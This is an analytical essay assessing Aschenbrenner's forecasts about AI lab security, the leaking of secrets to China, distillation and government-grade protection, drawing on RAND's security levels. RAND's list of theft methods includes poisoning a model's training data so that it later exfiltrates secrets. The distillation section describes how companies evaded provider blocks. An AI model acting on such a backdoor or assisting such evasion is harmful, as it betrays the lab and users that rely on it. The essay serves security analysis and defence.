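If the reviews are roughly right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's model weights had better than startup-grade security by December 2026. SL1, the level that best matches a startup, is about two levels below the reviews' ratings.

The 2026 rating does not establish that the labs have moved up two levels since Aschenbrenner wrote. Measuring the improvement would require a rating of the same company from about June 2024, on the same scale and with similar access to evidence. Aschenbrenner's remark about startups cannot serve as that rating, because he did not assess the labs against RAND's scale. The 2026 rating is compatible with OpenAI having climbed nearly two levels, if he was right, or about one level or a little less, if he was exaggerating and OpenAI was already at SL2 in 2024.

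Google's level 0 is no better as a starting point. It may not describe any company, and if it does, it describes a different one. It is also much too coarse. Google's 2024 scale put everything below about SL3 into level 0, so a lab could do a great deal of work, be rated just below SL3 in December 2026, and still count as level 0.

Anthropic comes closest to providing a before-and-after comparison of its security, since it moved from its ASL-2 standard to ASL-3 in May 2025. The company described specific new controls, which is decent evidence that its security improved. But Anthropic wrote both standards and decided for itself when it had met them, and neither corresponds exactly to a RAND level.

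Ratings from any two years are also hard to compare because AI agents have made every class of attacker on RAND's scale more capable. If the reviewers scored the labs against RAND's goals, a lab at SL3 in both years must have strengthened its defences considerably. If they instead checked for the measures on RAND's 2024 list, a lab could keep the same rating while becoming easier to steal from.

### Whether China could get in easily

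The ratings support Aschenbrenner's claim about Chinese intelligence more than his claim about startups. A lab at SL3 has defences designed to stop criminal groups, and on RAND's scale a standard operation by a leading cyber power would have a good chance of getting past them. Rosen, Anthropic's August statement and the reviews all agree on this, and Anthropic did not dispute it in its objection to the reviews.

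The ratings suggest that stealing the weights would not be easy for a state, but that the labs cannot count on stopping it. If a lab really is at SL3, a small team with a modest budget should usually fail, and an attacker would need a larger and more patient operation. That is not "trivial" in the sense that Aschenbrenner used the word to Patel. But the most capable states routinely run operations of this size, so China could attack a lab without making it a special priority.

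Aschenbrenner's description of lab security as startup-grade may still be right for algorithmic secrets, which the reported reviews did not rate. Many of the controls required for an SL3 rating don't apply to the places where employees discuss methods. For example, OpenAI could have moved its weights from SL2 to SL3 since the 2023 breach without making its staff forum any harder to break into.

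## The forecast that leaks would hand China the lead

A lab can have poor security without its country losing the lead in AI. For Aschenbrenner's forecast to come true, China would have to actually take an important method that it couldn't have obtained another way at about the same time. It would also need the chips, data and engineers to use the method, and the gain would have to outweigh whatever advantages the American labs still had.

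If each of those four steps were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent (0.8^4). The 80 per cent is invented for illustration, but someone could accept everything Aschenbrenner wrote about the labs' security and still reasonably doubt that leaks would decide the race.

### What a lead is worth in computing power

Aschenbrenner's estimate that the secrets are worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power assumes that methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year. A lead of *L* years is then worth 10^(0.5 × *L*) times as much computing power.

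In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a slightly lower rate, with the computing power needed to reach a given performance halving every eight months. At that rate, methods become about 2.8 times more efficient each year (2^(12/8)).

| Length of the lead | Value at half an OOM a year | Value if required computing power halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
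| 1 year | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 32 times | 23 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 64 times |

The two rates are close, but they probably come from the same research. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, relies on estimates by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and the RAND report cites an Epoch study of language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and an MIT group calculated about threefold a year for openly available models. The yearly rate is therefore better supported than the other part of the calculation.

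The length of the lead matters far more, and Aschenbrenner had much less evidence for it. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. But he also wrote that they had published nearly everything until about 2022, so researchers in both countries presumably started from similar methods. If they were level at the start of 2023, the Americans would be two years ahead at the start of 2028 only if Chinese researchers made just three years' worth of progress in those five years. A four-year lead would mean they had made only one year's worth.

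Leaks could hand China the lead if American labs made a major discovery that China had not, which is what Aschenbrenner expected. There was little sign of an American lead of this kind when he wrote. Kannegieter quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that the company's internal models "are not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free.

The conversion into computing power also assumes that a method is worth the same to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with older and newer methods and measuring how much computing power each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM, an older design, needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much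 to reach a higher level. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave roughly the same benefit at every size.

So some of the most important methods mainly help whoever has the most chips. A Chinese lab with a smaller cluster might gain much less from a stolen method than the American lab that invented it. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way to commercial models. They estimate that two advances, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data, account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude. Google's researchers published both. The historical trend therefore mostly reflects published methods, and is weak evidence of how much one lab could gain by keeping its methods secret.

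In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure the value of secrets more directly. They used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to divide the differences in test scores into four parts: computing power, progress shared across the industry, the developer's own advantage, and factors specific to each model. For the best models, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Over the period, the computing power behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5.

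Private know-how mattered much more for smaller models. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as a typical small developer. If this pattern holds, stolen methods would help a Chinese company build good models cheaply and stay close behind, but would do less to put it ahead. Two limits of the study favour Aschenbrenner's case. It ends just as reasoning models were arriving, and it calculates computing power from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which probably misses much of the later training that makes those models good at reasoning.

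### Patel's objections

Aschenbrenner's main answer to such doubts is that the next breakthrough would be different in kind. He thought that once labs ran short of training text, extra chips would not help anyone who lacked the new method. He told Patel that China would be "stuck" without it and "off to the races" with it. This assumes that China could not find the method independently, and that it would not also need skills, data or hardware that it cannot steal.

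Patel challenged both parts of the forecast. He first suggested that much of a lab's strength lies in the intuition of people such as Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT models, and that this intuition can't be copied like a file. He added that export controls would leave Chinese labs with somewhat different chips, so they would have to make different trade-offs and probably rewrite the software. Aschenbrenner expected China to work out the engineering anyway, but he did not directly answer the point about hardware.

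Patel saw a problem with that reply and asked why Chinese engineers could not also find the simpler idea at the top if they could master the hard, unwritten part by themselves. Aschenbrenner began his answer with "I don't know" and then told the story of German physicists and graphite.

He had already conceded that he expected the new method to look fairly obvious in retrospect. He had also named the leading candidates in a public essay: reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), synthetic data, and something like the self-play that let DeepMind's AlphaGo surpass human Go players. By June 2024, any Chinese researcher could read which approaches the Americans were exploring. Which version worked and how to make it work remained secret.

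Patel then argued that inventions often arrive in several places at once, because earlier discoveries make the next step visible to everyone. He had heard from the historian Richard Rhodes that Soviet physicists believed they could improve on the American bomb, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, ordered them to copy it. Patel took this to mean that the Soviets would have had a better first bomb without the stolen design. The story also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, since the Soviets did steal a design and build from it, and even a capable rival can save time and reduce risk by copying something that works.

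Aschenbrenner answered that a two-year lead "makes all the difference". When Patel doubted that the lead would be that long, Aschenbrenner argued that even six months would matter a great deal. He believed that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves, and that this might speed up progress so much that a one-year lead equalled five orders of magnitude. That would make a short lead valuable, but only if the acceleration happened while the lead lasted. This argument also no longer relies on the essay's calculation, in which six months is worth less than a doubling of computing power.

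### The graphite story

Aschenbrenner takes the story of Fermi's unpublished graphite measurements from Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. Fermi had found that graphite would work, but Walther Bothe, at Heidelberg, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Aschenbrenner calls Germany's turn to heavy water a "decisive wrong path" that doomed its effort.

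Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, partly supported this in a 2000 account. He thought Bothe's error steered the Germans away from graphite, and he blamed the error on impurities in the sample. Ordinary graphite contains traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Leo Szilard knew this and pressed American manufacturers for purer material. In Bethe's version, a published American figure could have alerted the Germans, but the Americans' real advantage was practical knowledge of how industry makes graphite.

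The historian Mark Walker disputes that the Germans were simply misled. In his account, another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out the problem of impurities, and German army officials understood that graphite might work if it were pure enough. They judged that purifying it would cost too much, while they could get heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. If Walker is right, the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's paper that Hanle had not already told them, although American confidence in graphite might have changed their view of the cost.

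Even if Bethe's version is right, "doomed" is too strong, because heavy water also works as a moderator and Germany never gave its project anything like the money and labour of the American one. Secrecy helped because Germany happened to make a mistake, and a lab cannot count on its competitors to do the same. Silence can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

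The comparison with AI fails most clearly on how much the inventor can hide. Fermi could conceal that graphite worked, but a company that sells a new kind of model shows every competitor that the approach works, and often roughly what it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this property observability, and they give "the concept of reasoning models" as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

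### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are also the best test of the forecast. In September 2024, three months after the essay, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. This was close to the breakthrough Aschenbrenner had described. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year on its index of AI capabilities, compared with 6 points for other models.

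In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar in quality to OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out only in December. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less computing power for training. A Chinese company therefore had a method that American labs considered a major secret, or something very like it, about four months after the o1 preview.

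The speed fits Aschenbrenner's forecast, but several explanations would produce the same dates.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it | What is public about R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | OpenAI's unpublished details or mistakes in DeepSeek's code; a suspect, an intrusion or a defector | None of these |
| Independent discovery | DeepSeek's dated notes, code and failed experiments from before o1 | An important part of the method, which DeepSeek published in February 2024 |
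| Publication | Close matches between R1's method and earlier papers | OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning had produced o1 |
| Hiring | Someone who knew o1's method and then joined or advised DeepSeek | No named person |
| Distillation | Records of DeepSeek's accounts; peculiarities of American models in R1's answers | Accusations by OpenAI and American agencies |

The most specific evidence supports independent discovery. DeepSeek described the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in a paper on mathematical reasoning seven months before o1 appeared. Its later paper on R1 describes an experiment, R1-Zero, that trained a model without examples of reasoning and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. If DeepSeek reported this accurately, its researchers did not need to see o1's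 reasoning to get most of the way to a model like o1.

Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote after reading the paper that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He could compare the two methods, which almost nobody outside OpenAI could do. But he could not tell from a paper how DeepSeek got its ideas, so "independently" was partly a guess. Still, OpenAI had no obvious reason to be generous to DeepSeek, which it was accusing of distillation that same month.

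Publication probably helped as well. OpenAI kept the recipe for o1 secret but announced that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Competitors could learn from this which experiments were worth running. DeepSeek may well have been working on something similar already, and o1's success would have been a good reason to move people and chips onto it.

Hiring is harder to assess because it leaves little trace. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs. She is a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and argues that confidentiality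 agreements cannot stop people from taking general expertise to a new employer. This evidence shows how easily knowledge could move, but it doesn't connect anyone to R1, and a researcher who uses what they learned at a previous job is not necessarily a spy.

Theft remains possible. Someone at OpenAI could have passed on a few sentences about which approach worked, and DeepSeek's engineers could then have done all the work described in its papers themselves. A tip that small might never show up in the code. But the public record can be explained without theft, and the case for theft rests on the labs' weak security and China's general record of espionage.

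By Epoch AI's figures, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly outscored OpenAI's o1 in March 2025, about three months after o1's full release. Google presumably did this without secrets stolen by Chinese spies. It has far more computing power than DeepSeek, and its researchers go to the same parties as OpenAI's, so gossip and hiring may have helped. Still, its speed suggests that a strong lab could follow o1 quickly without help from a foreign intelligence service.

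DeepSeek's achievement also cost more than it first appeared to. Its published figure of $5.6 million covers only the computing power for the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this leaves out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek could use a good idea, whatever its source, because it already had thousands of chips and experienced engineers. A poorer company would probably have got much less from stolen notes.

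### Distillation by six Chinese companies

To distil a rival's model, a company sends it a large number of questions, keeps the good answers and adds them to its own training data. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American labs object when a competitor does it to their models, and their terms of use forbid it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into its Kimi K3 model. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors of industrial-scale campaigns, according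 to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published in September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

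According to the agencies, the companies bought access through cloud providers and resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and hid their locations using grey-market services called "transfer stations". When an American lab blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. The agencies advise labs to watch for accounts with implausibly heavy use, share information about suspects, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less valuable.

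The section on DeepSeek leaves open how the company built R1. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI's o1 is not among them. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The agencies may be counting the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August, after the stated period. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o, which was available in time, to train the original R1. That would have improved R1 as a general model without revealing how OpenAI trained o1.

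OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which made the full reasoning, the valuable part, hard to copy. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that the web pages it collected might contain some. The accusation and the denial both come from interested parties, and OpenAI and DeepSeek hold the records that could settle the matter.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". Five months earlier, Toner had told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow so closely. She relied on public information, and the agencies may have secret evidence. But in the advisory they support their claim mainly with the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how much the models improved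 as a result.

The volume of copied text is a poor guide to its effect. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, or about 0.1 per cent of the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. The copied text could still matter a great deal, because the later stages of training use far less data and depend on the quality of that data.

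Copying answers also has a technical limit. A model that has learned only to imitate can go wrong after a mistake its teacher never made, because it has no example of how to recover. If it had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error at each step, it would finish a 10-step task about 90 per cent of the time but a 100-step task only about 37 per cent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* makes this point about the long tasks that frontier models now do. A company can reduce the problem by adding its own reinforcement learning, which again takes skill and computing power.

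Aschenbrenner's security chapter is about spies, hackers and loose talk, which could give China the weights or the unpublished methods. Distillation is different, because a distiller poses as a customer and collects the model's answers. Toner points out that this cannot steal a model wholesale. Just Security emphasises the fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion in the campaigns disclosed in February, but the distillers did not need to enter a lab's network. Even a lab with perfect internal security would be exposed to distillation for as long as it sold access to its models.

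Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that the result is similar if China gets American capabilities by deceit. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data in this way might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. But the difference matters for the forecast, because a distiller needs an existing model to copy, usually one its owner has already released. Distillation therefore helps a company follow, whereas stolen research could let it use a method before the inventor has released a product.

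### After the two-year window

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. He correctly predicted that American labs would make a major breakthrough in that time and what general form it would take. Chinese companies also had the resulting capability well before the deadline. No public evidence shows that they got it through a leak, and there is no publicly attributed theft of a frontier model's weights.

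He did not specify what would count as a leak or how anyone could tell that one had not happened. A successful espionage operation might stay secret for decades, so the forecast could be right even though it is unconfirmed. His milder, conditional version is almost impossible to test.

The larger fear, that China would take the lead, is easier to check. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind (range 4 to 14). Mahmood (2026) cited the seven-month figure to a congressional committee in April and dates it to 2 January 2026.

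Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) gives the underlying figures: R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Stanford and Epoch can both be roughly right, because Stanford measures the gap in scores and Epoch measures it in time, and a lead of a few points can take months to make up. But Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which conflicts with Epoch's ranking.

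Even the length of the delay depends on how one measures it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American model's score exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 140, and American models scored 138 in January and 143 in May. Counting from January makes China look four months further behind than counting from May. More recently, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this figure doesn't compare countries.

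The seven-month delay is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner expected from well-kept secrets, and secrets explain only part of it. In his essay, methods and computing power each improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold combined. At that rate, seven months equals a factor of about 3.8 (10^(7/12)). If a Chinese lab had a third of its American rival's computing power, that would account for a factor of 3, and its methods would be only about 1.3 times less efficient. The one-third is an assumption, but some of the delay must come from a shortage of chips.

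Aschenbrenner could argue that the gap is short because the secrets leaked. He wrote in 2024 that failing to protect them was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. If so, the gap should have begun to widen once OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their security, but the public figures for 2026 show no clear sign of this. This is a weak test, because the new measures may not stop a state, and distillation could have made up for any secrets China no longer received.

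## Whether only government-level security would be enough

In arguing for government help, Aschenbrenner assumes that espionage will come in two stages and that private companies can cope only with the first. In 2024 he doubted that China's leaders had fully grasped what AGI would mean, so he thought the labs faced only ordinary economic espionage. He expected that once they did, they would spend billions of dollars and assign thousands of people to infiltrate American labs, perhaps with help from special forces.

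On this view, the labs need to improve their security faster than China's interest grows, not make it perfect at once. That goal is more achievable than some of his rhetoric suggests.

### Trading firms as a model

For the first stage, Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street as a model. These firms make money from patterns in prices that their competitors haven't found, and they keep their secrets even though someone could pass them on in an hour. He thinks the labs could do the same, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need the full details of any one breakthrough, which is few enough for a company to vet and watch closely.

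This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a short, simple idea is impossible to protect. But trading firms mostly defend against other trading firms, a threat RAND would class as industrial espionage (OC3), so their record is weak evidence of how they would fare against a state. Trading firms also have leaks. In April 2024, two months before the essay appeared, Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two former traders, alleging that they had taken a valuable secret strategy. The parties settled that December.

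Trading firms also commonly pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months or longer, and by then many of the secrets they know are out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have this option. Both are based in California, which generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one lab and start at another within days.

### The military model

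For the second stage, Aschenbrenner proposes something much closer to a weapons programme:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like the most secure military bases
- close checks on where every piece of hardware came from, and chips that keep data encrypted while they work
- all researchers working in SCIFs, the sealed rooms in which American officials handle classified intelligence
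- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave
- approval from several people before anyone can run code
- regular simulated attacks by the NSA

He wants the same protection for data centres that serve customers as for those that train models. He expects the customer-serving centres to hold most of a lab's computing power, so the lab would be tempted to run its automated researchers there, which would require keeping the model weights there too.

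A rich company could do much of this itself, such as building an isolated data centre, hiring guards and paying skilled hackers to test its defences. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would add legal powers and experience. It can investigate employees far more thoroughly than a company can, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack.

Aschenbrenner offers only one estimate of the difference this would make. An unnamed expert told him that theft of the weights would still be likely after a private crash programme, but that the chance could fall below 10% under a government project. The estimate does not cover theft of methods, which Aschenbrenner considered more urgent. It also compares two extremes. The expert gave no figure for a middle option, in which the lab stays private but the government vets its staff and the NSA tests its defences. Aschenbrenner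 uses "government help" and "a government project" almost interchangeably, although the first is a much smaller step.

### What it would take to keep a method secret

RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic secrets is a better guide to what companies could do alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would work. The team compared the two sets of scores and adjusted any level whose defences were too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts at length. Nearly all the participants specialised in security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how well the defences would work than how much they would hinder AI researchers.

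The report lists 44 ways to steal a method. RAND had already identified 38 of them for weights, and six are new:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with a model's training data so that it later copies secrets to a less secure place

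The experts worried most about attacks that work through people. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees. This supports Aschenbrenner's complaints about secrets leaking at parties and through office windows. RAND's third security level includes a measure to stop people from spying through windows.

The main defence in the report is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among separate groups so that few people know them all. The researchers illustrate it with a fictional employee, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data it uses. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. The table shows how she gets this information at each insight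 security level.

| Level | Main change | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Secure logins, encrypted messages, monitored computers | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Codenamed projects, access lists, staff monitoring, no personal devices for research | A member of the other project writes a summary that omits the recipe; the system logs the transfer and raises an alert |
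| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each project, soundproof rooms, travel rules, searches at the exit | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked |
| ISL5 | One top-secret project per person, government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living on site | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; an administrator forwards her question, and the answer arrives on a physical drive |

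At ISL2, Dr Chen loses a little time, but the lab is much better protected because someone who breaks into her account no longer gets the recipe. At ISL5, she can't have the conversation that might have led her to a better question. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and RAND acknowledges that confining each person to one project would be particularly hard for them.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two security levels but disagreed about the highest ones. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. The experts disagreed more about whether protecting the secrets justified hindering research than about how much security would hinder it.

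Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support Aschenbrenner's main point in a weaker form. They write that some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 "might not be achievable without governmental assistance or involvement". They also agree with him that companies should start early, because secure buildings, staff vetting and trusted suppliers can take years to arrange.

RAND's report describes what it would take to protect a given secret from a given attacker, but leaves companies to decide which secrets warrant that protection. It calls it "highly contested" whether society would be better off if widely useful methods spread or stayed under control, while Aschenbrenner treats the answer as obvious. Someone could accept every level in RAND's table and still think that most methods belong at ISL2.

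RAND is more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner about ordinary Chinese espionage, though. He recommends the practices of secretive hedge funds against it, which sound roughly like ISL3, a level RAND compares to the security of defence contractors and other regulated businesses. But ISL3, like SL3, isn't meant to stop the routine operations of leading states. That requires ISL4, where companies may already need the government. ISL3 might stop a Chinese company that bribes an engineer, but a routine operation by Chinese intelligence could well succeed. If RAND is right, the labs would need some of the military measures before they became a top priority for China.

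### The SL5 Task Force

Since March 2025 a non-profit group has been trying to work out how a lab could reach Security Level 5 (SL5), which means protecting its weights against a top-priority state operation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the project, which brings together people from AI labs, data centres, chip suppliers and government. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 within months of deciding to, but don't expect every lab to adopt it now.

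The task force's main result so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues), a preliminary draft published in March 2026. It concentrates on what a lab must begin years in advance, with the aim of making SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. The plan resembles Aschenbrenner's list in many ways. A lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building, with hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave, so that even an attacker who had defeated all the software protections could not copy the weights out quickly.

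That limit also applies to the lab's own engineers, who would have to carry large files between buildings on encrypted drives. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, and the draft warns that the limit might make this infeasible. It lists the problem as an open question, along with whether any encrypted long-distance connection can be trusted to withstand attack by a state. It also identifies security gaps in today's AI chips, which a lab can't fix alone because manufacturers need years to design new features.

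The draft is most useful on the question of government because it identifies what a private company can't do alone. It sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity and has them fill in a questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form. But a company can check the answers only against sources that private parties may lawfully use, so it can't consult intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign handler. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether a lab could reach SL5 without government involvement. Their suggestions include classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers, all of which fall well short of a government takeover.

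A government role in vetting has better support than Aschenbrenner's broader claim, because companies can buy secure buildings, guards and encryption but not access to the information the state holds about people.

The task force has made modest progress. It had about 40 members in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical group alone had 100. The draft lists Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, as contributors, though it notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. It is still version 0.1 of a set of requirements, and building the security they describe is much harder than writing them.

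In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) wanted the whole effort finished in one to two years and thought it was about three years late. The institute predicts on its page that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, which is when Aschenbrenner most feared a theft.

In the same talk, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps trying some SL4 measures. The reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If her estimate was right, the two labs had made little progress in the year and a half since her talk.

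She agrees with Aschenbrenner that SL5 requires the government and industry to work together, but thinks that SL4 does not. She doubts that the labs could simply copy the government's methods. She argues that clearances take too long, that the usual strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much, and that top engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. She would prefer to adapt government practices where possible and develop new ones where it isn't.

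### The price in speed

Aschenbrenner responds to the fear that security would slow American research by arguing that keeping 90 per cent of the speed and all of the secrets is clearly better than going at full speed and having everything stolen. That is true, but the comparison assumes that theft is certain without the security measures and impossible with them.

A more general version lets both chances vary. Let *p* be the chance that China steals the secrets without the measures, and *q* the chance that it steals them anyway with the measures in place. Count a year of American research as worth 1 at full speed, 0.9 with the measures, and nothing if China gets it. The measures are then worth having when

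0.9(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

If *p* is 50 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.5, so *q* must be below about 44 per cent. Measures that slowed the labs by a tenth would therefore be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of theft by only six percentage points. The table gives results for other risks and for a hypothetical slowdown of 30 per cent, since the highest security levels would probably slow the labs by more than 10 per cent.

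| Chance of theft without the measures | Risk must fall below this if research slows by 10% | Risk must fall below this if research slows by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 20% | 11% | Never worth it |
| 50% | 44% | 29% |
| 80% | 78% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Aschenbrenner's argument belongs in the bottom row, where any reduction in the risk justifies the slowdown. But his conclusion also holds under much weaker assumptions. Someone who thinks theft is about as likely as not should accept a 10 per cent slowdown in exchange for fairly modest protection, though someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should refuse it even if the measures worked perfectly.

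The unnamed expert's estimate would justify far greater sacrifices, at least for weights. Suppose "likely" means a 60 per cent chance of theft after a private programme, and "single digits" means 9 per cent under a government project. The government project would be worthwhile even if it halved the speed of research, because 0.5 × 0.91 is about 0.46, compared with 0.4 for the private programme. This conclusion depends almost entirely on two probabilities from someone whose reasoning is unknown.

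The calculation also favours Aschenbrenner's case by treating a stolen method as worthless to the United States. American labs could still use the method, and might have more chips to use it on. If half the value survived a theft, *q* would have to be below 33 per cent, instead of 44, when *p* is 50 per cent.

The other, more serious problem is that he counts all American progress as the national edge, when a lead is the difference between two countries' progress. If American labs at full speed advance 100 units a year and Chinese labs, without stealing anything, advance 80, the American lead grows by 20 units a year. Slowing the American labs by a tenth would halve that growth to 10 units. If *p* is 50 per cent, even perfect security would then only break even.

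Aschenbrenner would reply that China would make almost no progress without American secrets, so his original calculation would be right. The argument about slowing down therefore depends on how fast Chinese labs can advance by themselves. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1, apparently after doing much of the work independently, which suggests that Chinese labs can move quite quickly.

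His stronger argument is that a lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for better security loses ground to its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from keeping secrets from China. Each lab therefore has a reason to do too little, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did more. A rule that applied to every lab would remove that disadvantage. This is a good argument for government requirements, but it doesn't show that the government must run the labs or guard them itself.

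### Objections to a national security project

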